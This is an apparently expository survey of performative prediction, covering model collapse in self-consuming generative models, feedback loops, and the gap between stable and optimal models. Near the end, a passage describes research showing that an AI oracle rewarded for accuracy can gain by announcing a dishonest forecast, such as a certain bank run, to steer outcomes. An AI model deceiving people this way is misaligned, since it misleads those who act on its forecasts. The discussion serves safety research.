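The result on stable mixtures extends to several learners. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* defines a joint mixture as a probability distribution over whole profiles. The mixture is ε-stable if, on the data it produces, no learner could lower its average loss by more than ε by switching to one fixed model. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm and the losses are bounded, the uniform mixture over the profiles from T rounds is ε-stable in expectation, with ε equal to the largest Regret/T of any learner. The proof applies the single-learner argument to each learner in turn, so it doesn't limit the number of learners or their influence. The nine learners that failed the convergence condition can still find a stable joint mixture if their forecasts and outcomes are bounded.

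It matters that the mixture is joint, because forecasts can be worse if each learner draws independently. Suppose two video sites forecast whether a film will succeed, and it succeeds exactly when both forecast 1 and therefore promote it. A mixture that draws the forecasts (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability is always right. If each site instead draws 0 or 1 independently with equal probability, each is wrong a quarter of the time. Its average squared error is then 0.25, and a fixed forecast of ¼ would lower this to 0.1875 on the same data. During learning, the shared history coordinates the draws. To keep using the mixture afterwards, competing firms would have to agree on which past round to replay, and they may not want to.

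The guarantee is weaker for data with memory. Farina and Perdomo let the data in round t depend in any way on all the models so far, which covers the rules of Brown and colleagues and those of Lee and Zrnic. They call a sequence of models stable if, on the data that actually appeared, its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by an amount that shrinks to zero. No-regret algorithms produce such sequences without further assumptions about how the population responds.

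Under the share rule, if the models approach a limit θ, the data approach D(θ). If the loss and distribution map are continuous, θ must then be stable, which makes it an ordinary equilibrium. If the models never settle, there may be no equilibrium to deploy. When the data have no memory, the developer can instead stop learning and draw from the mixture of models from earlier rounds, because deploying a model again produces the same data as before. When the data have memory, they also depend on the models deployed earlier, so deploying a model again may not bring back the data it was trained on. For example, suppose listeners enjoy a style of music until they have heard 1,000 playlists of it and then tire of it. A site can predict them almost perfectly for 1,000 rounds, but every model it draws from those rounds will be wrong in the next one.

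Comparison with a fixed model is also less informative than it seems, because the fixed model is evaluated on data shaped by the learner's deployments rather than on the data it would have produced itself. Brown and colleagues remark that regret lacks a clear interpretation when the data adapt to the learner. Suppose a bank's first model predicts a high risk of default, the resulting high interest rates permanently drive away reliable borrowers, and half of the remaining borrowers default at random. Forecasting 50% from then on gives a stable sequence with an average squared error of ¼. A lower first forecast might have kept the reliable borrowers and brought the later error close to zero, but the bank can't find this out because its data contain no record of those borrowers and it can't restart with the original population.

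## What are the stable solutions when a generative model is trained on its own output?

A generative model produces new text or images that resemble its training data. People post some of its output online, where developers collect data for the next model, so the samples themselves become training data. If a share λ of the new data comes from the deployed model θ and the rest is real, the distribution map is

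D(θ) = λp_θ + (1 − λ)p_real,

where p_θ is the distribution of the model's samples and p_real is the distribution of the real data.

Developers usually fit such models with log loss, −log p_θ(x), whose average is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the data. Suppose the data are unlimited and the model can represent any distribution. Retraining then returns the training distribution itself:

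G(p) = λp + (1 − λ)p_real.

Each round multiplies the difference between p and p_real by λ. If λ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem the real distribution is the only equilibrium. If λ = 1, retraining changes nothing and every distribution is an equilibrium, just as every forecast came true in the watch-time example without a signal.

Hardt applies this rule to language models, where p gives the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) in each context. He shows that the model still converges to the real distribution if the share of real data shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. The difference from the real distribution falls to 1/(t + 1) of its initial value after t rounds if the real shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, whereas it never falls below half its initial value if they are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. But an actual language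 model only approximates its training distribution, and its errors can build up, as drift did in partly performative data, to ten times a single round's error when λ = 0.9.

### A Gaussian that trains on itself

If the model is a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the developer fits only its mean θ, with loss ½(x − θ)², then L = λ and β = γ = 1. The feedback strength ρ is therefore λ, so the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers every λ below 1.

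If the developer fits the variance as well, the averages of x and x² both contract by λ towards their real values. With μ and σ² for the real mean and variance, the fitted variance follows

σ²ₜ₊₁ = λσ²ₜ + (1 − λ)σ² + λ(1 − λ)(μₜ − μ)².

The last term appears because a mixture of two bell curves with different centres is wider than the two curves are on average. Once the means agree, the gap between the fitted and real variances also shrinks by a factor of λ with each retraining. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and variance 1, the first model has mean 1 and variance 1, and λ = ½. The fitted variance first rises to 1.25, then falls to 1.19, then 1.11, and continues back towards 1. If the real data aren't Gaussian, the equilibrium still has their mean and variance, but it is only the best Gaussian fit to them.

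### Finite samples

With λ = 1 and only 100 samples a round, the model drifts from its starting point. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, which is on average 1% too low at this sample size. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. Most runs end with less than that, with a median of about 13%, because a few runs with large variances raise the average.

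Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) uses this corrected estimate and proves that the expected standard deviation still shrinks geometrically, although the expected variance stays constant. With 100 samples, the expected standard deviation shrinks by about 0.25% a round. Shumailov and colleagues had already proved that the standard deviation of a one-dimensional Gaussian converges to zero, an example of model collapse.

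When a Gaussian model is repeatedly retrained on finite samples of its own output, in the limit it produces the same value every time. With maximum-likelihood fitting, that value is random, with the same mean and variance as the first model, so it is about as informative as a single sample from that model. Every Gaussian would be an equilibrium if the samples were unlimited, but only those with zero variance are equilibria when the samples are finite.

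A little real data prevents this. If each of the 100 samples has a 10% chance of being real, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of the real variance.

Rare kinds of output can disappear much sooner than the overall spread of outputs. Suppose 1% of a model's images show a particular bird. The probability that a sample of 100 images includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and models trained only on such a sample can't produce the bird again. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) finds that calculations with exact sample counts capture these losses over a limited number of rounds, while Gaussian approximations miss them.

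The number of samples per round also matters. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that a linear regression retrained on its own noisy answers diverges in one data regime and converges in another. A simplified calculation suggests how both can happen. Each refit adds a random error to the weights, with variance proportional to 1/n for n samples. If n stays the same, the weights follow a random walk and never settle. If n doubles every round, the variances have a finite sum and the weights converge, though not necessarily to the right values.

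### Keeping the old data

These calculations assume that the developer discards the old data before each refit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that adding new data to the old can avoid collapse. In the Gaussian example, suppose the developer starts with 100 real data points, adds 100 samples from the latest model each round, and refits to the whole pool. The expected variance then never falls below 99.4% of its value in the first fit. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so it can change the model less.

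But keeping old data slows the correction of a bad first model, as pooling did for forecasts with self-reinforcing feedback. Hardt shows that if samples are unlimited and a tenth of each new batch is real, the difference from the real distribution shrinks like t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Halving the difference then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the developer has already completed. If the developer instead replaces the data each time, it takes seven more rounds.

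### Stability near the best model

Real generative models can't represent every distribution, so let θ* be the model in the available set with the lowest log loss on the real data. Bertrand and colleagues prove that θ* is an equilibrium for any mix of real and synthetic data. By definition, no model in the available set has a lower loss than θ* on the real data. The same is true on samples from θ*, because a distribution has the lowest expected log loss on its own samples (Gibbs' inequality). So θ* also has the lowest expected loss on the mixture.

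This proof does not require a fixed-point theorem, a convex loss, or a convex set of models. It applies to neural networks of any size if a best model exists, samples are unlimited, and the model's output follows p_θ exactly.

Other equilibria may exist. Suppose a coin is fair, but the developer must choose between a model that produces heads 50% of the time and one that produces heads 90% of the time. The first model is θ*. If λ is above about 0.58, the second is also stable, because it generated so many of the tosses in its training data. So retraining may reach θ* only from some starting points.

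The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues accordingly covers only models that start close to θ*. They write the mix as a ratio r of synthetic to real data, so λ = r/(1 + r). Retraining converges to θ* if

r(1 + Hε/γ) < ½.

ε is the Wasserstein distance between the best model's samples and the real data, γ is the curvature of the expected loss at θ*, and H limits how much the curvature varies between data points. The condition therefore requires a set of models that fits the real data well, a good first model, and enough real data in every round. Even if ε = 0, r must be below ½, so the synthetic share λ must be below one third.

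The proof uses the implicit function theorem to calculate the derivative of the retraining map at θ*. If the derivative has size below 1, retraining is a contraction near θ*, as in a local version of Banach's theorem. When the best model fits the real data perfectly, the derivative is exactly λ, so the limit of one third comes from a loose bound in the proof, not from the retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) tightens the bound and requires only that Hε < γ and r < γ/(2Hε). If Hε/γ = 0.1, for example, the new condition allows a synthetic share of up to 83%, compared with 31% before.

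Both theorems require γ to be positive, which often fails for neural networks. In many networks, doubling one weight and halving another leaves every output the same, so the loss is flat in that direction and γ = 0. Developers also can't easily measure H or ε for a large model. The theorems make it plausible that retraining is stable near a good model, but they don't give a safe share of synthetic data for any particular system.

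Bertrand and colleagues also retrained image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and on 70,000 photographs of faces. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. Every model they trained only on its own output got steadily worse. In other runs, they kept all the real images and added r synthetic images for each real one. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model was stable at every ratio up to r = 1. On faces, it was stable for r below ½, but quality could deteriorate at r = 1.

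The CIFAR-10 result fits the looser condition of Ferbach and colleagues. The results for faces show that training errors can still accumulate at shares the idealised theory allows. Unlike the Gaussian, which lost diversity, the diffusion models produced images that became less faithful to the real ones over the rounds but covered more of their variety. A different type of model showed the opposite trend on CIFAR-10.

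When several models train on each other's output, the best fit to the real data is generally no longer an equilibrium. Suppose model A trains half on its own real data and half on output from model B, and B does the same with A. If both can represent any distribution, A's equilibrium is a mixture of two thirds its own real data and one third B's. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) studies models that can represent only some distributions. It analyses what happens near an equilibrium, if one exists, without attempting a general existence proof.

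### Samplers that leave some noise

Gibbs' inequality makes θ* an equilibrium only if the samples follow the fitted distribution exactly. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, fall slightly short of this. They learn to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise, but the last part of the reversal is numerically unstable, so samplers stop a short time t₀ before the end. Even a perfectly trained model then produces

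e^(−t₀/2)·x + √(1 − e^(−t₀))·noise

instead of x, where the noise is a standard normal variable.

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove that retraining on such samples still has exactly one equilibrium. Each round multiplies the distance between two distributions by at most √λ·e^(−t₀/2), measured by a version of Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances. Banach's theorem applies again, this time to distributions instead of weights, so the shape of the network's loss doesn't matter. The equilibrium is a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the real data. A share 1 − λ of it has passed through the sampler once, a share λ(1 − λ) twice, and so on. For any fixed t₀ above 0, the equilibrium differs from the real distribution unless the real data are already standard Gaussian noise.

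The equilibrium loses fine structure most. With λ = 0.9 and t₀ = 0.01, the variance keeps about 91% of its original difference from that of pure noise, but features that only a polynomial of degree 20 can detect keep 49%. As λ approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches pure noise. At λ = 1, any leftover noise makes pure noise the only equilibrium, whereas every distribution would be an equilibrium without this flaw in the sampler.

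Khelifa and colleagues show that the ideal process converges to the real distribution if t₀ shrinks to zero over the rounds. In practice, score estimation (the part of training that teaches the network to remove noise) becomes harder as t₀ gets smaller, which limits how fast t₀ can shrink. They also prove that if each round adds an error of at most δ, the model is within δ/(1 − √λ·e^(−t₀/2)) of the ideal equilibrium in the long run, which is about 18δ with the numbers above.

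Khelifa and colleagues tested this prediction over eight rounds of retraining on CIFAR-10, with real data making up 10% to 90% of the training set. The models moved towards the predicted equilibrium, faster with more real data, then levelled off at some distance from it. The generated images also lost fine detail. Early stopping can't explain this loss, because it adds fine-grained noise to images. Khelifa and colleagues attribute the loss to smoothing by the trained network, which their ideal equilibrium doesn't include. The experiment therefore supports the prediction of convergence more than the claim that early stopping is a main cause of collapse.

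### Models that label their own training data

Classifiers can also train on their own output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example in which users post photographs with automatic tags, and developers later collect the tagged photographs to train the next tagger. Suppose two thirds of a group of healthcare workers are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them. A classifier that minimises errors will tag them all as nurses, while one that picks tags at random in the same proportions as its training data will keep the share of nurses at two thirds.

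Now suppose half of all new tags come from people and half from the model. With the error-minimising classifier, the share of photographs tagged "nurse" tends to 5/6. But if an early model had tagged everyone as a doctor, the share would tend to 1/3. "Doctor" would remain the most common tag, so the model would keep using it. Both outcomes are equilibria, whereas the random tagger has only one equilibrium, the correct share of 2/3.

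Taori and Hashimoto prove a general bound for data that accumulate in this way. If the bias of the model's tags never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ, whatever the mix of tags in those data, feedback adds a total bias of at most δ/(1 − λ), where λ is the model's share of new tags. The proof bounds the bias round by round and uses no fixed-point theorem. The bound applies to any type of network, but the condition on δ is demanding, and the error-minimising classifier fails it badly when the training data are ambiguous. The bound also assumes that the photographs don't change, which is reasonable for tagging but less so for systems that influence what people post.

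The experiments broadly agree with the bound. Feedback was stable in a CIFAR image-classification task but amplified gender bias in a task of labelling people's roles in photographs. Language models became more toxic and repetitive when they were trained on their own completions of toxic prompts. This effect was much weaker when the models drew words at random than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

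### When people select the output

People rarely post everything a model produces. Midjourney, for instance, offers four images per prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset contains the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues model this by letting a user see K samples and pick each with probability proportional to e^u(x), where u(x) is the user's reward for output x. For large K and λ = 1, one round of retraining gives

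pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x)·e^u(x).

Suppose users value paintings one unit more than photographs, and 1% of the first model's images are paintings. Each round multiplies the odds of a painting by e ≈ 2.72, so paintings make up 60% of the output after 5 rounds and 99.6% after 10. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model to produce high-reward output while penalizing movement away from the original model. The penalty has weight 1/t, so it shrinks with each round.

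With selection, a distribution is an equilibrium only if all its outputs have the same reward, whereas without selection every distribution was an equilibrium at λ = 1. The proof that retraining converges to the highest-reward outputs doesn't use a fixed-point theorem either. It shows that the average of e^u(x) rises every round by an amount proportional to the variance of e^u(x), so the average can stop rising only when the variance is zero. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that the first model already produces the highest-reward outputs with positive probability.

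When training includes real data, the real distribution is no longer an equilibrium unless users are indifferent between its outputs. If half of the real images are paintings and λ = ½, the equilibrium share of paintings is about 67%. When outputs fall into finitely many categories, an equilibrium exists for every λ by Brouwer's theorem. The theorem applies because selection and mixing form a continuous map on the set of probability distributions over the categories, which is convex and compact. For the mixed case, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^u(x) stays above its initial value, and that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if r < 1/(K − 1). With four images per prompt, this condition holds when the synthetic share is below 25%.

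They illustrated these results on CIFAR-10 with a classifier in place of the users. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class, the class proportions still became more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real images, with r = ½, kept the proportions about equal while the reward rose and then levelled off.

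Real data are a weaker safeguard if the people selecting the output want to distort the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that on CIFAR-10, adding a limited amount of real data moves the output towards the real distribution but doesn't defend against such an attack.

Users' tastes may also change in response to the model. If people come to prefer the style they see more often, a model that trains only on selected output can end up producing only paintings or only photographs, just as either group could take over the population when the better-served group grew. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses retraining when preferences and the model change together, and gives a method for choosing which reference data to add, and how much, to steer the process towards a desired equilibrium.

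## Is a stable model a good model?

A stable model can have a higher performative risk than the optimum, as in the coin example. The gap depends on how fast the loss changes with the data and on how strong the feedback is.

### A bound on the distance to the optimum

Let θ_S be a stable model, θ′ any other model, and d the distance between them. Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L_z per unit of change in a data point. On the data from θ_S, the stable model is the best fit, so by strong convexity θ′ does worse by at least γd²/2:

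R(θ′, θ_S) ≥ PR(θ_S) + γd²/2.

Deploying θ′ moves the data by at most Ld, which can lower its loss by at most L_zLd:

PR(θ′) ≥ R(θ′, θ_S) − L_zLd.

Combining the two gives

PR(θ_S) − PR(θ′) ≤ L_zLd − γd²/2.

If θ′ is a performative optimum, the left-hand side is at least zero, so d ≤ 2L_zL/γ. This bound is Theorem 4.3 of Perdomo and colleagues, and it holds for every stable model and every optimum, even when ρ is above 1 and retraining doesn't converge.

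The same inequality limits the difference in risk. Its right-hand side is largest at d = L_zL/γ, so no model's risk is more than (L_zL)²/(2γ) below that of a stable model. The corresponding bound in their paper is at least four times as large. With L_z = γ = 1 and L = 0.1, a stable model is within 0.2 of every optimum and its risk is within 0.005 of the lowest. Halving L would halve the distance bound and quarter the risk bound. The distance bound can be loose. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, it is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

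If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the developer can add a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the first model. For models at most 1 apart and L below 1, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining with a suitable penalty reaches a model whose risk exceeds the lowest by order √L/(1 − L). The inequality above gives a tighter bound. The penalty is at most α/2, so the excess is at most α/2 + (L_zL)²/(2α). Setting α = 2Lβ gives ρ = ½, which is enough for convergence, and makes the excess of order L. With β = L_z = 1 and L = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.0125.

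### A stable model with the highest risk

The bound is weak when L_z is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. Here is one of those problems, with specific numbers and an invented setting.

A film site chooses how far to tilt its recommendations, from −1 (only comedies) to 1 (only thrillers). Viewers' tastes z follow the tilt θ, with z = 0.75θ. The site gains when its tilt matches their taste and loses some revenue from reduced variety, so its loss is

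ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + ½θ².

For a fixed taste z, the best tilt is θ = z. Each refit therefore multiplies the tilt by 0.75, and retraining converges to 0, the only stable model. But the performative risk is

PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + ½θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. Starting from a tilt of 1, the site's loss goes from −0.25 to −0.141 and then to −0.079, so every round of retraining makes it worse off. The first refit nevertheless appears to improve the loss from −0.25 to −0.281, because the site evaluates it on viewers who have not yet reacted.

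Here L_z = 1, and the theorem allows the stable model to be up to 1.5 from an optimum. Every permitted tilt is within 1 of 0, so the bound rules out none of them. If θ could range from −10 to 10, L_z would rise to 10 and the difference in risk would rise from 0.25 to 25.

The example depends on a part of the loss that retraining ignores. The loss can also be written as

ℓ(z; θ) = ½(z − θ)² − ½z².

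The term −½z² rewards the site for strong tastes. It doesn't depend on the model being tested, so removing it wouldn't change which model fits best at each refit, when the data are fixed. But without the term, the stable model would have a loss of zero, making it the best choice for a site that only wants to predict tastes, even though it is the worst choice for a site that profits from strong ones.

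Preferences about the outcomes themselves therefore have no effect on retraining. If a hospital adds the cost of each illness to its loss, its refits don't change, but a different model may now have the lowest performative risk. Even the model with the lowest risk may not be good for the people concerned. The film site's optimum, for example, pushes all its viewers towards one genre.

### When minimising the risk directly is feasible

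A developer who wants the optimum has to minimise the performative risk, which can be difficult even if the loss is strongly convex. The film site's risk is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere. The coin's risk is also concave when its feedback a is between ½ and 1, although retraining still converges. Minimising a concave function by small steps leads to an edge of the allowed set, but the function may be lower at another edge.

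Miller and colleagues show when this difficulty doesn't arise. Their main extra condition, mixture dominance, is that a fixed model θ₀ has no higher loss on data from the average of two other models than the average of its losses on the data from each. Under this condition, the performative risk is convex whenever ρ ≤ ½, because its curvature is at least γ − 2Lβ. The film example shows that this threshold is exact, since its risk is concave for every ρ above ½. When ρ is between ½ and 1, retraining can therefore converge reliably to the model with the highest risk.

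Strong feedback doesn't always prevent convexity. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a pollster predicts the margin of an election, and a forecast of a large margin discourages people from voting. If the outcome shifts in proportion to the model's parameters, the error of a linear forecast is an affine function of them. The expected squared error is therefore convex in the parameters, however strong the feedback.

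To minimise the risk, Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map from several deployments and then finding the model with the lowest risk under that estimate. When the data shift linearly with the model, this approach needs far fewer samples than methods that only compare the losses of deployed models. Unlike retraining, it requires the developer to deploy some models just to learn how the data shift.

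### A forecast that passes every continuous test

Perdomo shows that a forecaster who passes a demanding set of accuracy tests can still have nearly the highest risk. In the example, there are no features, and when the forecast is p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 otherwise. No single forecast is stable. But if the forecaster chooses at random, with equal probability, between ½ and a number just above it, the errors of +0.01 and −0.01 nearly cancel on any continuous test, as they did in the earlier medical example.

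The squared error of this lottery is about 0.25, the same as for someone who ignores the forecasts and always says 50%. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have had a squared error of only 0.01, because it almost brings about what it predicts. (Perdomo describes ½ as the worst forecast. The exact maximum is 0.2501, at 0.49 and 0.51.)

Retraining alone would bring the forecast close to the lottery. The forecast starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with each refit, reaching ½ after 50 rounds. Each refit reduces the squared error on the latest data by 0.0001, but over the 50 rounds the risk rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

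The two optimal forecasts have the same risk under squared error, yet one nearly guarantees the event and the other nearly prevents it. If the event is a war, the choice between them matters far more than the difference between 0.01 and 0.25. Perdomo points out that a developer can instead use a loss that rewards the desired outcome as well as accuracy.

### An optimum may not exist

Perdomo and colleagues state that performative optima, unlike stable models, always exist if parameters may take infinite values. This is false without some condition on the distribution map. Let forecasts θ range from 0 to 1, let the loss be (z − θ)², and let the outcome be

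- z = θ + |θ − ½| when θ ≠ ½
- z = θ + 1 when θ = ½

The risk is (θ − ½)² except at θ = ½, where it is 1. A forecast of 0.49 has a risk of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.499 has a risk of 0.000001, but no forecast has a risk of zero, so no forecast is optimal. Allowing infinite values would not create an optimum, because the missing one is at ½, in the middle of the interval.

The stable forecast in this example is 1, with a risk of 0.25. Refitting raises any forecast below 1, because the outcome is higher than the forecast. At 1 the outcome is 1.5, but the forecast can't go any higher, so refitting leaves it at 1.

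An optimum exists if Θ is compact and, whenever models θ₁, θ₂, … approach θ, the risk of θ is no higher than any limit of their risks. The second condition is equivalent to the set of points on or above the graph of PR being closed. To see why an optimum exists, consider a sequence of models whose risks approach the infimum of PR. Because Θ is compact, a subsequence converges to a model in Θ, and by the second condition that model's risk equals the infimum.

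This condition holds if the loss is continuous and the data are bounded and vary continuously with the model. It doesn't require convexity, which is why the waste-plant example has an optimum but no stable model. Even without an optimum, if the risk has a lower limit, some model has a risk as close to that limit as the developer likes, so the lack of an optimum is seldom a practical problem.

### A forecaster rewarded for accuracy

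A developer might hope to get honest forecasts by rewarding accuracy. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score when reports don't influence the outcome. Negative squared error is one example. When reports do influence the outcome, let f(p) be the probability that an event happens after a forecaster reports probability p. An honest forecast is then a fixed point, p = f(p).

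*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecaster usually does better by reporting something other than an honest forecast. The work is motivated by a proposed design for safe AI called an oracle, which makes forecasts but takes no other actions. Such a system would still affect the world if people acted on its forecasts.

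A short calculation explains the result. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p, and let g be the slope of G. For a smooth proper score, the expected score of a report p is

G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p),

and its slope in p is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term pulls the report towards the probability that results from it. The second comes from the forecaster's influence on the event. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the fixed point can be the best report only if g(p)f′(p) is also zero, which would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and honest.

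In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at 10% and at 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. But a report of 100% leads to a run 94.6% of the time, for an error of only 0.054, and this turns out to be the lowest of any report. A forecaster that minimises squared error would announce that a run is certain, although an honest forecast of 10% was available.

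For squared error and a best report strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope to zero gives the size of the dishonesty:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

If raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the event's probability by 0.2 points, the reported forecast can be wrong by up to 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues report that errors above 5–10% were common in their simulations. Their bound for general scores also shows that choosing a score whose slope g is small compared with g′ can reduce the error.

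For a yes-or-no event, the developer can make this ratio as small as they like. If G(p) = e^(−kp)/k, the size of g is 1/k times that of g′. With k = 100, the best report in the bank example is about 9.4%, and the actual chance is about 9.8%. This score also makes the forecaster favour the fixed point with the lowest chance of a run. Reversing the sign of the exponent would make it favour the highest, so the developer has to know which outcome is better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no score can make their bounds arbitrarily small when the forecast covers more than two outcomes.

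### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

The developer can instead remove the second term of the slope. A stop-gradient is an instruction, available in common machine-learning software, to treat a quantity as constant when computing slopes. Treutlein and Hudson, in a post on the Alignment Forum, consider a forecaster with a stop-gradient on f(p). Its training follows only

g′(p)(f(p) − p).

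When g′ is positive, this is zero exactly at the fixed points. With small enough steps, training converges to a nearby fixed point if f′ is below 1 there. In the bank example, f′ is below 1 at 10% (0.4) and 90% (0.64) but above 1 at 60% (1.225), so training ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer this design to maximising the score for two reasons. The forecasts are honest, so people can base decisions on them, and the forecaster doesn't optimise its choice among fixed points. If there is only one fixed point and it is safe, these properties are enough. If there are several, the starting point and the details of training determine which one results. The design avoids deliberate steering, but training can still end at the 90% forecast.

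Ordinary training can produce the same effect without any special instruction. If the developer records an outcome and then adjusts the forecast to score better on it, the adjustment doesn't reward influencing the outcome, which is already fixed. Training only on historical data doesn't reward influence either, because the system's predictions can't change the past. Some other common methods do reward it. For example, a developer who tries various reports and learns the average score of each measures each report's effect on the world along with its accuracy.

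The incentive can also return unnoticed. Developers often run many versions of a training procedure and keep the settings with the best results. Treutlein and Hudson warn that judging each version by its total loss favours procedures that maximise the score directly. In the bank example, developers would choose a procedure that predicts a run with certainty (error 0.054) over one that settles on an honest 10% (error 0.09). A trained system may also pursue some other objective on new questions, even if its training rewarded the right thing.

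Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a system that searches for fixed points might shape events to find one. They consider forecasts safest when the system can't influence the outcome, but allowing only those would exclude most forecasts in this field. For public forecasts of a bank run, a stop-gradient seems the better default, since minimising squared error favours the run. Someone would still have to check which equilibria exist and start the system near a good one.

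### Prediction sets at equilibrium

A user may care less about whether a stable model is optimal than about how far to trust its predictions. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer takes cases that the model was not fitted to and scores how badly each actual outcome fits the model. With 99 such cases and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new person contains every outcome that scores no higher. The guarantee requires the new case to come from the same distribution as the 99, and this may no longer be true once people react to a new model.

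Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when such sets remain valid on the data from a stable model. They assume that a stable model exists and measure changes in the data by total variation distance. Let L_TV be the sensitivity in this distance. If the deployed model is within ε of the stable one, and the developer sets the cutoff on fresh data collected after fixing the deployed model, then 90% sets contain the true outcome at equilibrium with probability at least

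0.9 − L_TV·ε.

The sets have 90% coverage on the deployed model's data. Moving to the stable model's data changes the probability of any event by at most L_TV·ε, so coverage falls by at most L_TV·ε.

In the paper's lending example, a bank gives loans to applicants above a cutoff, and a loan changes the chance of default by λ. If the density of scores is at most B, then L_TV is at most λB. With λ = 0.1 and B = 2, L_TV is at most 0.2, so using a cutoff within 0.05 of the equilibrium cutoff lowers coverage by at most one percentage point.

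They also prove that when L_TV is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited number of samples can guarantee both coverage and informative sets for every population with a stable model. A set is uninformative if it always contains every possible outcome. The proof uses two populations whose chances of a positive outcome are

min(θ + ε, 1 − ε) and max(θ − ε, ε).

The first population has its stable forecast at 1 − ε, where nearly every outcome is positive, and the second at ε, where nearly every outcome is negative. But for any given forecast, the chance of a positive outcome differs between the two by at most 2ε. If ε is small compared with 1/n, n samples aren't enough to tell the populations apart reliably, and a small set that is right for one is wrong for the other.

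This result concerns a guarantee for all such populations, so informative sets may still be possible for a particular population with strong feedback. The threshold of 1 also depends on how distance between models is measured. Doubling all those distances would make L_TV ½ for the same two populations, but they would be just as hard to tell apart. An L_TV below 1 is therefore not sufficient. Refitting must also bring models closer together, as it does in the convergence theorem when ρ is below 1.

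Even below the threshold, feedback means the guarantee requires more samples. In a construction with two populations, whose chances are a + L_TV·θ and a + δ + L_TV·θ, the stable forecasts differ by δ/(1 − L_TV), so a small uncertainty about the population becomes a larger one about the equilibrium. Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that the number of samples needed for a given error in coverage grows like 1/(1 − L_TV)², which is 4 times the usual number at L_TV = 0.5 and 100 times at 0.9.

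The method was tested on public credit data with simulated reactions by applicants. When the developer set the cutoff on old data, coverage fell well below 90% as the reactions got stronger. Retraining first and then setting the cutoff on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but the prediction intervals were wider.

Valid coverage doesn't make an equilibrium a good one. In Perdomo's example, a forecast near ½ leaves the event almost as uncertain as a coin toss, so a 90% prediction set has to include both outcomes. After a forecast of 0, a set containing only "no" would be right 99% of the time.
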